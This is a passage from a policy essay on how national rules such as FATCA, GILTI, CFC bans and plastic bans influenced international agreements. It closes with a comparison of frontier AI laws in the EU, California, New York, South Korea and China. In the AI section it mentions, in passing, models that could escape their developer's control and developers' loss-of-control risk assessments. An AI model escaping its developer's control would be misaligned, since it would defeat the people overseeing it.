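Money already spent on one system justifies spending on the next only if it makes the next one cheaper. Suppose a bank has spent 100 on FATCA, and building a system for the CRS from scratch would cost 150. The new standard would cost the bank another 90 if it can reuse 60 per cent of the FATCA work, but 130 if it can reuse only 20 per cent. A bank in a country with no FATCA agreement would still face the full 150.

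This differs from the spillover in Mideksa's model, where a leader's effort lowers the follower's costs. Here, American pressure made the followers pay for the work that lowered their costs. A country that can force others to build one system also makes it cheaper for them to accept a later one.

The Commission used the argument most strongly in its proposal of June 2013. Under existing EU law, member states had to exchange some kinds of information only if they had it available. The Commission dropped this condition for dividends, capital gains and account balances. It reasoned that the information "will certainly be available", because banks would have to report it under the agreements with the United States. It prepared no impact assessment, saying the matter was too urgent.

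This reasoning overlooked that banks would have to identify many more people, even though their systems could handle the right kinds of income. FATCA required a German bank to report Americans, but not to find out which of its other customers were resident in France or Spain. The first FATCA reports were also not due until 2015, so the agreements, like the joint British and American capital proposal of 1987, had no compliance record when governments chose to copy them.

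Banking trade bodies disputed how much banks could reuse. The European Banking Federation complained that the new standard made FATCA's "extremely challenging" requirements "even worse" and covered far more accounts, according to Agence Europe's *Publication of OECD global standard for automatic exchange of information* (2014). The British Bankers' Association gave the United Nations a more detailed answer. Its *Automatic Exchange of Information (AEOI)* (2014) reported that members had found about 200 points at which FATCA, Britain's agreements with its own dependencies and the CRS might differ, and that banks needed about four months to approve a budget and at least another 18 to deliver a system.

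Published estimates of the cost itself are scarcer and mainly cover FATCA. In 2012, before businesses had done the compliance work, the British government forecast that FATCA would cost British businesses about £1 billion to £2 billion over the first five years.

The BBA gave an example of how a small legal difference could multiply costs. If a country's law lets banks record tax residence only for customers from states already taking part, the banks must search all their files again each time another state joins. If new states join in three waves, a bank with a million customers reviews three million files instead of one million. Britain changed its law so that banks could collect the information once.

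Yet the BBA supported the standard. When FATCA appeared, the BBA had feared that nearly 200 countries would each write their own version, and it thought the CRS was the best way to prevent this. Its support is strong evidence that banks preferred one global rule to many national ones, just as airlines had preferred one global offsetting scheme to several charges. It is weaker evidence that banks found FATCA affordable.

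Privacy was the harder objection. Several European banking associations asked whether collecting so much data was proportionate, after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that a law on storing telecommunications records was invalid. The BBA suggested bringing back a minimum account size, which FATCA had and the CRS did not, but governments kept the broader rule.

### What the standard produced

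By late 2025, 116 jurisdictions were exchanging account information automatically, and 13 more had committed to start by 2028. In 2024 they exchanged data on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025).

The OECD also reports at least €135 billion in additional tax, interest and penalties since 2009. This figure includes exchanges on request, voluntary disclosures and offshore investigations, so it overstates what the CRS alone has raised. But some people presumably disclosed their accounts because they expected CRS reporting to expose them.

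Many countries find it harder to run the system than to pass laws for it. Of the 118 jurisdictions whose laws the Global Forum has reviewed, 97 per cent had adequate legal frameworks. The Forum also reviewed how 108 of them applied the rules in practice, and rated 68 "on track", 19 partially compliant and 21 non-compliant. The weak point was often the tax authority, so a delegate in 2014 who cited existing bank systems as proof that the system was feasible would have missed the problem.

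Although the standard was modelled on an American law, poorer countries make up 54 of the 129 jurisdictions committed to it, and 41 of those 54 had begun exchanging data by the end of 2025, according to the OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025*. Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026) reports that the poorer countries taking part received data on 53 million accounts in 2024 and sent data on 21 million.

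### The United States stays outside

The United States is not among the 129 and instead keeps FATCA and its bilateral agreements. One of the stricter CRS rules requires banks to identify the people behind investment entities in countries that do not take part. In 2014 the OECD treated the American system as equivalent on this rule, accepting that it was "compatible and consistent" with the CRS for the United States not to require this. Its reasons included that FATCA already existed, closely resembled the CRS and had its own withholding tax.

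Other countries' tax authorities get less information from the American system than from the global one. Suppose a Brazilian resident hides $2 million in a shell company's bank account. If the bank is in Zurich, it must identify the person behind the company and report the balance and income to the Swiss authorities, who send the information to Brazil. If the bank is in Miami, the reciprocal agreement covers some interest and other American income, but not the account balance or the identity of the company's owner. In 2012 the six governments spoke of "pursuing equivalent levels" of exchange, but Congress never passed the law needed for American banks to report as much.

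The BBA had warned that customers who wanted secrecy would move their money to countries that had not joined. The United States, which originated the rules, is one of the places that gains from this leakage.

The United States has little to gain from joining the CRS because it already receives data on its own taxpayers' accounts through FATCA. Joining would impose costs on American banks and send more information abroad. Other governments could not easily retaliate, because none had a threat comparable to withholding tax on American securities.

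The US Treasury still presented the standard as an American success. IPS's *OECD in “Game-Changing” Move to Halt Tax Evasion* (2014) reports that in February 2014 the Treasury told IPS it was "proud to lead the charge" and predicted that the standard would help it sign more bilateral agreements. Although the standard had come from the American agreements, the Treasury said countries would see how far those agreements "reflect this new international standard".

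### From an American tax to a global minimum

American companies had been shifting profits to subsidiaries in places with very low taxes. In 2017 Congress applied a minimum tax to these companies' foreign profits, which it called "global intangible low-taxed income", or GILTI. The parent company owed American tax of at least 10.5 per cent on most of its subsidiaries' profits, less a credit for 80 per cent of the foreign tax the subsidiaries had paid. The law exempted a 10 per cent return on tangible assets such as factories.

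Governments were then discussing a global version, and the OECD's consultation paper of February 2019 proposed a rule that would draw on parts of GILTI. The American tax was useful evidence that one country could tax the profits of subsidiaries in dozens of others, and that companies could do the calculations. It did not show whether other countries' tax authorities would manage as well, and the harder calculation remained untested.

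More than 130 governments agreed in October 2021 on a minimum of 15 per cent for large multinationals. A group has to reach it separately in each country, whereas GILTI let companies average their taxes across all foreign countries. Three rules decide who collects any shortfall:

- **Domestic minimum tax.** The country where the profit arises may collect the shortfall first.
- **Income inclusion rule.** Otherwise, the parent company's country collects it.
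- **Undertaxed profits rule.** If neither does, other countries where the group operates may collect it.

Suppose a group earns $100 in country X, which charges no tax, and $100 in country Y, which charges 25 per cent, so its average foreign tax rate is 12.5 per cent. Leaving aside exemptions for assets and payroll, GILTI charges 10.5 per cent of the $200, or $21, less 80 per cent of the $25 paid in Y, so the group owes $1. Under the global rules, the tax paid in Y does not reduce the tax due on the profit in X, and the group owes $15. American experience therefore provided evidence about minimum taxes in general, but not about the country-by-country test that accounts for most of the extra revenue in this example.

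According to Grant Thornton, the United States agreed to the 2021 deal but never passed laws to implement it. The 2021 statement included a promise to consider how GILTI could coexist with the new rules, so the American claim to equivalence dates from the deal itself. Without a matching American law, the undertaxed profits rule would have let other countries tax American groups on low-taxed profits, including profits earned in the United States. This would have put pressure on American companies through their business abroad, much as the United States had used its own market to press foreign banks.

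The United States responded with a threat, as it had to the European carbon charges. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the global deal had no force in the United States, and a tax bill before Congress that spring would have raised taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes the United States considered unfair. In June the G7 governments agreed to accommodate the American system, and lawmakers removed the provision, according to RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*. Congress kept GILTI under a new name and tightened it from 2026 by raising the rate to 12.6 per cent and ending the exemption for tangible assets. It also raised the credit to 90 per cent of foreign tax, and companies could still average their foreign taxes across countries.

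On 5 January 2026 the OECD published the "side-by-side" arrangement. Groups with an American parent can elect a top-up tax of zero under both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. Domestic minimum taxes still apply to them, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). Governments that had already enacted the minimum tax committed to implement the change, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026).

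The table applies the 2026 rules to the same group, with the same simplifications. It shows the tax due on top of the $25 paid in Y.

| | European parent | American parent |
|---|---|---|
| X has no minimum tax | $15, to the parent's country | $2.70, to the United States |
| X has its own 15 per cent minimum tax | $15, to X | $15, to X |

Equivalence matters only if X does not collect the minimum tax itself, in which case the American group pays less than a fifth of what its European competitor pays. The arrangement also weakens X's reason to collect. Previously, X could tax American groups up to 15 per cent knowing that another country would take the money if it did not. Now X may do better by leaving the profit untaxed if it wants to attract American companies.

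Other countries can ask the Inclusive Framework, the group of governments that negotiates these rules, to assess their tax systems for the same treatment. On 1 January 2026 the United States was the only country that qualified.

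## What made some national rules persuasive

A good record evidently did not decide alone how much of a national rule negotiators adopted. Governments decided to copy the reporting system in the American law on foreign accounts before any bank had filed a report under it, yet that law left more of its wording in an international text than any other rule in the six cases. Spain's rule on bank provisions had nine years of data behind it, but the Basel Committee took only the general idea.

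The table counts years until negotiators seriously took up the subject, which for CFCs was October 1984. The row on costs is mostly judgement, because nobody measured other states' costs in a comparable way.

| | CFC sprays (Montreal) | Sulphur trading (Kyoto) | European carbon price (ICAO, IMO) | Joint capital proposal (Basel I) | Spanish and Canadian bank rules (Basel III) | FATCA (Common Reporting Standard) |
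|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in force | 6 | 1½ | About 1 | 0; British ratio 7 | Spain 9, Canada 27 | 0 |
| Compliance data | Good | Good, but only two years | Emissions reports; little on cost | None for the joint text | Long, but one downturn barely begun | None |
| Share of activity covered | One use, about a third of sales by 1983 | No greenhouse gases | Flights and voyages touching Europe | Most of a bank's business | Spain: domestic loans; Canada: most assets | Americans' accounts only |
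| Similarity of others' costs | Mixed | Doubtful | High for airlines | Low for Japan and France | Low | Fairly high; banks disputed it |
| Copyable as text | European freeze yes, American ban hardly | In outline | Monitoring methods | Yes | Principle only | Almost all |
| Leverage | Weak abroad | American participation | Strong, but others retaliated | Access to London and New York | None | 30 per cent withholding |
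| Durability at home | Lasted | Lasted, but its sponsor left the treaty | Long flights suspended within a year | The accord replaced it | Spain's loosened; Canada's lasted | Lasted |
| Result | Treaty on different lines | Trading without the fine | Cheap offsets; no shipping rule yet | Same structure, softer weights | Discretionary buffer; looser leverage limit | Near copy, wider coverage |

### What went with influence

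Six cases cannot separate seven features, especially when several features arrived together. The patterns here are guesses that one more case could overturn.

A long compliance record did little by itself to get a rule into an international text. FATCA and the joint British and American capital proposal supplied the most wording with no record, while the American ban on CFC sprays supplied none despite an excellent one. The strongest counterexample is Canada's ceiling on bank borrowing, which was 27 years old and put no pressure on anyone, yet Basel III contains a rule recognisably derived from it. Bank failures in countries without such a ceiling also strengthened the case for it. Records did change how opponents argued. After good American results on sprays and sulphur, opponents mostly argued that conditions were different elsewhere, which is a narrower dispute.

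National rules were more persuasive abroad once a few governments had rewritten them together. Six governments turned FATCA into a model agreement before the OECD adapted it, and two had already reconciled their definitions of bank capital before ten others joined in. Rewriting a rule jointly removes features that make sense in only one country. The European Community's freeze on CFC capacity is an exception. Its member states had written it jointly and proposed it as a global rule almost word for word, but it failed because it suited countries with idle factories, which the member states had and others did not.

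Pressure seems to have worked where its targets could not retaliate. Foreign banks needed American securities, and Japanese banks needed access to both London and New York. When the Union charged foreign airlines for whole flights, China could hold up aircraft orders, and the Union dropped the charge on long flights within a year. But aviation is the hardest case for this explanation, because ICAO's members still agreed to design a scheme less than a year after the Union's retreat. The explanation also comes from looking at the outcomes, so it deserves less confidence than a prediction would.

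National rules mostly provided evidence only about the activity they covered. American experience with hairspray did not settle what it would cost to replace CFCs in refrigerators, and two years of sulphur allowance prices could not show the cost of cutting carbon dioxide. FATCA is the strongest counterexample, since governments went from a rule about Americans to a rule about nearly everyone, partly on the argument that banks had already paid for the systems.

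In Brandt's model, the similarity of costs is decisive, but in practice negotiators could often adjust a text to fit the differences. Japan's banks were far short of capital by the British and American measure, and counting 45 per cent of their unrealised share gains as capital closed much of the gap. Shipping fits this pattern worst. The draft's targets, prices and dates can all be adjusted, but members have been adjusting the text since April 2025 without adopting it.

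A rule's failure at home mattered less to its influence abroad than one might expect. The Basel Committee passed over Spain's rule before the worst of the Spanish losses appeared, so those losses cannot explain its decision. Other governments finished Kyoto's trading rules without the United States, and the European charge on flights influenced later negotiations even though it was suspended.

### Had governments already decided?

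Perhaps none of this matters, because governments sign only what they had already chosen to do. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested this on the CFC cuts that countries made in the late 1980s. Their theory treats the ozone layer as a good that every country enjoys whoever pays for it. In the simplest textbook version, country i has income wᵢ and divides it between its own consumption xᵢ and protecting the ozone layer qᵢ. All countries enjoy the same total protection. If they also have the same tastes and costs, every country that contributes will settle on the same private consumption x*, so that

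qᵢ = wᵢ − x*.

Cuts should therefore rise linearly with national income even if countries don't cooperate and each does what suits it best given what the others are doing, which economists call Nash behaviour.

Murdoch and Sandler found a nearly linear relationship between countries' income and their cuts after allowing for differences in taste, and concluded that the cuts were consistent with Nash behaviour. An earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, reported that income and two measures of taste explained most of the variation in cuts between countries. On this reading, the first Montreal targets formalised cuts that governments were making anyway.

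The data are open to doubt. Wagner (2009), in a paper that reused the 1997 title with a question mark added, showed that the emission figures were largely estimates and overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to UNEP. Wagner also argued that the method used to fill gaps in the data had helped produce the link with income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that these were the right figures to use because policymakers at the time were responding to them. That is a reasonable defence for what a government believed about its neighbours, but it is less convincing for the government's own cuts, which it could usually measure better than an outside institute.

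Even with perfect data, a straight-line relationship between national income and CFC cuts would not prove that the Montreal Protocol only codified what countries would have done separately. Richer countries used more CFCs, so an agreement to cut everyone's use by the same percentage would also produce bigger cuts in richer countries. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the emissions expected if countries acted separately with those expected if they cooperated, and concluded that the protocol did more than codify separate choices.

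The finding is also weak evidence against persuasion. In Brandt's model, a country that sees a neighbour cut emissions cheaply lowers its estimate of its own costs and then cuts more, purely out of self-interest, which is also Nash behaviour. If German can-makers reformulated their sprays after studying American ones, German emissions would fall before any treaty, and Murdoch and Sandler's test would count the fall as voluntary. The test therefore helps show whether the treaty added anything, but it is little help in judging whether the American rule had already changed minds.

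Sunstein also concludes that the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by defecting although all would do better by cooperating. He bases this on estimates that the country would gain from the Montreal cuts even if it made them alone. But a government can fail to do what would benefit its country, and the United States had not extended its own rule beyond aerosols when the talks began.

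The argument also fits the other cases poorly. Japan's banks were not about to raise their capital by the required amount, and Luxembourg was not about to send account data to Germany.

### Industry's share of the credit

Another rival explanation credits firms. A company that must already obey a costly rule at home gains if its foreign competitors must obey it too, so it lobbies for a treaty, and the diplomats' evidence makes little difference. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the alliance between DuPont and environmental groups as one of "the green and the greedy". DuPont stood to profit from substitutes and could expect little resistance from refrigerator makers, since CFCs were a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

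If firms' interests mainly explain which national rules influenced international negotiations, the influence should be strong where a home industry wanted its foreign rivals bound by the same rule, and weak elsewhere. The CFC case fits, and so does the first Basel Accord, since American banks wanted their foreign competitors bound. Spain's banks also complained that foreign competitors were not bound by their rule, but the Bank of Spain could not impose it on other countries' banks and loosened it at home. Such a complaint can lead a government to weaken its own rule as easily as to promote it abroad.

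FATCA is the clear exception. The law put most of its burden on foreign banks, so American banks had no competitive disadvantage that they wanted foreign banks to share. American power companies sold their electricity at home, so they had no foreign rivals for the Kyoto Protocol to bind either.

Industry's role therefore explains two of the six results rather well and the rest badly. It also overlaps with evidence more than the objection implies. The forecast from DuPont and its allies that substitutes would soon be ready was evidence, and it was more believable because they would have to deliver the chemicals to profit.

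### Many bans, no treaty

The most serious objection is to how the cases were selected, since in each one an international text followed the national rule or nearly did. Even if five of the six rules were easy to copy, that would be weak evidence that ease of copying made them persuasive if fifty others were just as easy to copy and had no effect on negotiations. Some of the six cases ended badly, which reduces the problem, but a proper test needs a subject on which many countries had legislated and the talks still failed.

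Plastics are one example. The Nordic Council of Ministers (2024), a body for cooperation between the Nordic governments, counted 141 countries that had banned or restricted at least one plastic product. Rwanda banned plastic carrier bags in 2008. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly adopted a resolution, based on a draft by Rwanda and Peru, to negotiate a binding treaty covering the "full life cycle" of plastic. Talks began that November and were due to finish in 2024, but the session in Geneva ended on 15 August 2025 without an agreed text.

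Supporters of a strong treaty cited the bans as evidence, just as American delegates had cited their country's spray-can rules. At the opening of the third session in Nairobi in November 2023, UNEP told delegates that Rwanda and Kenya "have shown that it is possible" to reduce single-use plastics. Rwanda's environment minister had cited the country's 2008 and 2019 laws when the assembly approved the talks, according to *UNEA 5.2* by Rwanda's Ministry of Environment.

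Rwanda and Kenya also cited the failures of their plastic bans. *Rwanda Calls for Ambitious Global Treaty to End Plastic Pollution*, a statement from Rwanda's environment agency, REMA, credits the bag ban with cleaner streets but says that plastic from neighbouring countries still pollutes Rwanda. Ayub Macharia, who represented Kenya in the talks, made the same point about plastic from Uganda or Tanzania in The Standard's *Oil producers stand in the way of a global treaty*. The Hill went further and reported that Kenya's ban had faltered for lack of a global rule. The same law thus served as evidence that a ban could work and that no country could make it work alone. Both claims can be true if a ban is easy to obey but hard to enforce at the border, though the second gives a sceptical minister a reason to doubt the first.

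Opponents used the bans differently. Reuters' *Trump administration memo urges countries to reject plastic production caps* (2025) reports that the United States, in letters dated 25 July 2025, urged several governments to reject limits on plastic production and additives, which put it at odds with more than 100 countries. The Japan Times (2025) quoted a State Department spokesperson as saying that "some countries may choose to undertake bans" while others might prefer better collection and recycling. On this view, 141 national bans show that countries can act without a treaty that requires it.

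The bans did work as a template. Mexico and Switzerland's *Further development of Article 3 on Plastic Products*, backed by more than 80 governments, would have phased out a list of products worldwide during the 2030s. The single-use items on the list were balloon sticks, straws, drink stirrers, cutlery, cotton buds with plastic stems, and carrier bags. A 2019 European Union directive had already banned all of these except the bags. The proposal allowed for different national costs through exemptions, longer deadlines and a right to opt out. Adding items would require a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

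It still was not adopted. In its closing statement in Geneva, China raised the familiar objection about transferability, that economies differ greatly in how much they depend on plastic, what substitutes they can get and how they manage waste. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025), delegates came closest to agreeing that each country should take national measures on plastic products, but some asked what the "point" was of a clause permitting what governments could already do.

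### Why the bans could not settle the production dispute

Roughly 100 countries wanted the treaty to limit how much new plastic the world makes, but the bans gave them almost no evidence about that. Only 33 of the countries with restrictions had restricted any polymer or monomer, the materials that plastic products are made from, and some of those restrictions covered only particular uses. A bag ban shows that shoppers can do without bags, but not how making less polyethylene would affect an economy.

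The Nordic report's figures show how much this leaves out. The world produced about 460 million tonnes of plastic in 2019, of which single-use products made up about 36 per cent, and output of new plastic could rise by 66 per cent by 2040. Suppose that every single-use product had disappeared in 2019 and the rest grew at the projected rate. Output in 2040 would be

460 × 0.64 × 1.66 ≈ 490 million tonnes,

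which is more than the world made in 2019 with the single-use products included. The real bans cover only a few of these products. The European Commission had made the same calculation about CFC sprays in 1985, and it was right then as well.

Better evidence that users of plastic can adapt might not have helped much, because countries that export oil and gas stand to lose sales from a production limit even if every user adapts without trouble. DuPont could hope to replace a cheap chemical with an expensive one of its own. Oil exporters usually have no such replacement to sell, and other industries make the paper and cloth bags.

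In the plastics negotiations, delegates argued less about feasibility than about whether "full life cycle" in the 2022 resolution included production at all. The Bulletin reports that some admitted privately that their reading was legal and political, not scientific. Delegates had also never agreed on a rule for voting when consensus failed, so a hundred persuaded governments could not outvote a few unpersuaded ones. The Basel Committee and the Kyoto conference also worked by consensus, but the holdouts there wanted changes to the terms, while several holdouts on plastics wanted the subject itself removed.

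Support from business did not break the deadlock over the plastics treaty. The Business Coalition for Global Plastics Treaty's *Restrictions and phase outs* asked for common lists so that governments would not write "vastly diverging" ones, and warned about trade in items that one country bans and another allows. These companies had a motive to seek common rules, as the industry explanation requires, but the plastics makers opposed to limits had a stronger motive to resist them.

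In 2026 the plastic treaty talks moved further from production limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August on an American memo about the treaty. The State Department would not comment on the memo but said it wanted an agreement "that all countries can join and implement". Norway's climate minister, who did not share the American view, said the memo matched what the Americans had said in the talks. By October the committee's new chair, Julio Cordano, thought a deal was possible in March 2027 (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026).

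Cordano's revised guide for negotiators appeared in early December. It offers wording that would leave either the production of new plastic or only the level of production out of the treaty, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press report. It keeps an option to phase out products that contain harmful chemicals, which the plastics industry opposes. Environmental groups were furious, as the title of Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch* suggests. Negotiators may still change the text when they meet in Nairobi in March.

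The plastics talks count most against the claim that national rules become persuasive when they are rewritten for others to adopt. Dozens of governments jointly turned their bans into a list for this purpose, but the list is still only an option. The talks fit the claim that a rule is evidence only for what it covers. They also fit the claim that market pressure makes rules persuasive, because no one fears losing access to Rwanda's market for carrier bags.

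### How a rule can work against a treaty

When evidence shows that a rule is cheap to follow, opponents can reply that markets will bring about the same change without a treaty. The American study of spray cans was open to this reply in 1984. The larger the apparent savings, the stronger the reply. Supporters of a CFC treaty could at least point to British and French can-makers who had passed up the savings. An advocate without such an example should probably spend less time on how cheap the rule was and more on who still has a reason not to follow it.

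A rule can also draw attention to the part of a problem that is easiest to solve. Governments ban plastic bags and aerosol sprays first because substitutes exist and few voters object. Other states can then accept the easy part, cite the many countries that have done the same, and treat the harder part as unproven, which it often is. In the CFC talks, a rule for the harder part came from a forecast by producers, but producers have offered no such forecast in the plastics talks.

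Finally, a national rule can limit what a treaty requires, as both sides' domestic rules did in the CFC talks of 1985. Packaging Europe reported that one WWF official called the chair's August 2025 draft of the plastics treaty "a collection of national and voluntary measures". A treaty that every country can join without changing its laws will require only what the least willing country already does. Some delegates in Geneva thought such a text would lock in the status quo for decades.

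A ceiling does less harm if governments can raise it later. In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to completely phase out the CFCs they had earlier agreed to cut by 50 per cent. Rwanda has asked for a plastics treaty that follows this "start-and-strengthen" pattern. In Geneva, other delegates proposed that reviews of the treaty's effectiveness should never lead to new obligations.

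## What national AI rules require and what compliance has shown

Negotiators seeking a treaty on frontier AI models, the most capable general models at a given time, could borrow from several binding laws. By December 2026 the European Union, California, South Korea and China had rules in force that affect such models, and New York's were due to start on 1 January 2027. The texts of these rules are easy to compare, but there is much less information about compliance, partly because the rules are new and partly because incident reports in California and New York are confidential.

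Most of these laws identify frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A developer can count these operations before release, but nobody knows how dangerous a model is until it has been tested. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws kept the threshold.

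| | In force | Who must comply | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Providers of models above about 10²³ operations; more duties above 10²⁵ | 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | $1 million per violation |
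| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2026; no fines for at least a year | Safety duties from 10²⁶; notices and labels for generative AI of any size | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| China, generative AI and labelling measures | August 2023 and September 2025 | Services open to the public, whatever the model's size | Suspension of the service; fines under older laws |

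### The European Union's two layers

The AI Act has two layers of duties for general-purpose models. The lower layer applies above 10²³ operations, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers above that threshold must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

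The provider of a model above 10²⁵ operations must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack. The European Commission's AI Office can apply the same duties to a smaller model if it considers the model risky enough.

The Act is vague about how to do any of this, so a code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply. Signatories agree to let outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's duties.

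Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, accessing models to evaluate them, ordering corrections and imposing fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Union has also postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

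### California's duty to publish a plan and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has to do the following:

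- publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it measures and reduces catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year;
- publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of models, normally every three months;
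- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- give employees who assess these risks an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish a basic transparency report. Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against risk staff who report a serious danger. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

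SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. It mainly penalizes developers for failing to publish or report required information, making false statements, or breaking their own frameworks. A developer that promises detailed tests therefore takes on a stricter legal duty than one that promises only to be careful.

### New York copies California, with a faster clock

California Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten act, on the New York State Senate's website, repeats California's definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic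 risk and a critical safety incident nearly word for word.

The rewriting delayed the law's effective date. Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1424* (2026) gives 19 March 2026 for the first version, whereas the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027.

New York administers its law differently from California. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Large developers must register every two years and share the cost of the office that supervises them. Those that fail to register can owe $1,000 a day, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). Registration opened in November, and the attorney general announced a new AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New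 York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. Of the laws in Illinois, California and New York, only Illinois's requires outside evaluation. Legislators in the other two states considered that requirement and dropped it.

According to CSIS, these laws resemble the European code because the same companies, academics and campaign groups helped draft several of them. The four similar laws are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if four governments had reached the same answer separately.

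### What Washington could undo

The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on them in 2025 and dropped it. An executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for a light national law that would replace the state laws.

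On 4 November 2026, the United States had no federal law overriding state AI rules, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state rules stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and state officials may let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead if that rule is at least as strict. The OECD granted the United States similar equivalence on bank accounts, but California offered it before there was any federal rule to recognise.

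### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies need a representative in the country. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so 2026 could not provide evidence on whether penalties work.

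China regulates the service a company offers to the public, regardless of model size. Under measures in force since 15 August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The national cybersecurity standards committee set out the test in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). Testers sample at least 1,000 of the model's answers, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a list of questions it should answer.

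These tests mostly cover political and other illegal content. They provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese services have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a hidden mark in the file's data and, in many cases, a visible notice.

### Frameworks that mostly existed already

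The large developers have found it easy to publish safety frameworks, but this is little evidence of the law's effect because most of them did so before it was required. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made this an industry practice. The law also lets developers put the required transparency report inside a "system card", which many of them already publish with a new model. The European Community's freeze on CFC capacity was similar, since producers already met it.

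The quality of the frameworks is a better test. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. In a separate tracker, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave Anthropic a B– for keeping its voluntary safety promises and every other leading developer a C or worse. Both are outside assessments, and the index predates SB 53, so it is useful mainly as a baseline.

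In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its latest releases. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said the company had not done so, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. If the allegation is correct, this is the kind of breach the law was written to address. But the allegation does not establish a violation, and only California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53.

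Outsiders also cannot easily tell which companies the American laws cover. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. It concluded that SB 53 would in practice apply only to those two companies. 張 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as the companies covered by the same threshold in New York. The laws count computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and outsiders can hardly measure this total. New York's list of registered developers should settle part of the disagreement. California's Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify them.

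### Incident reports that the public cannot see

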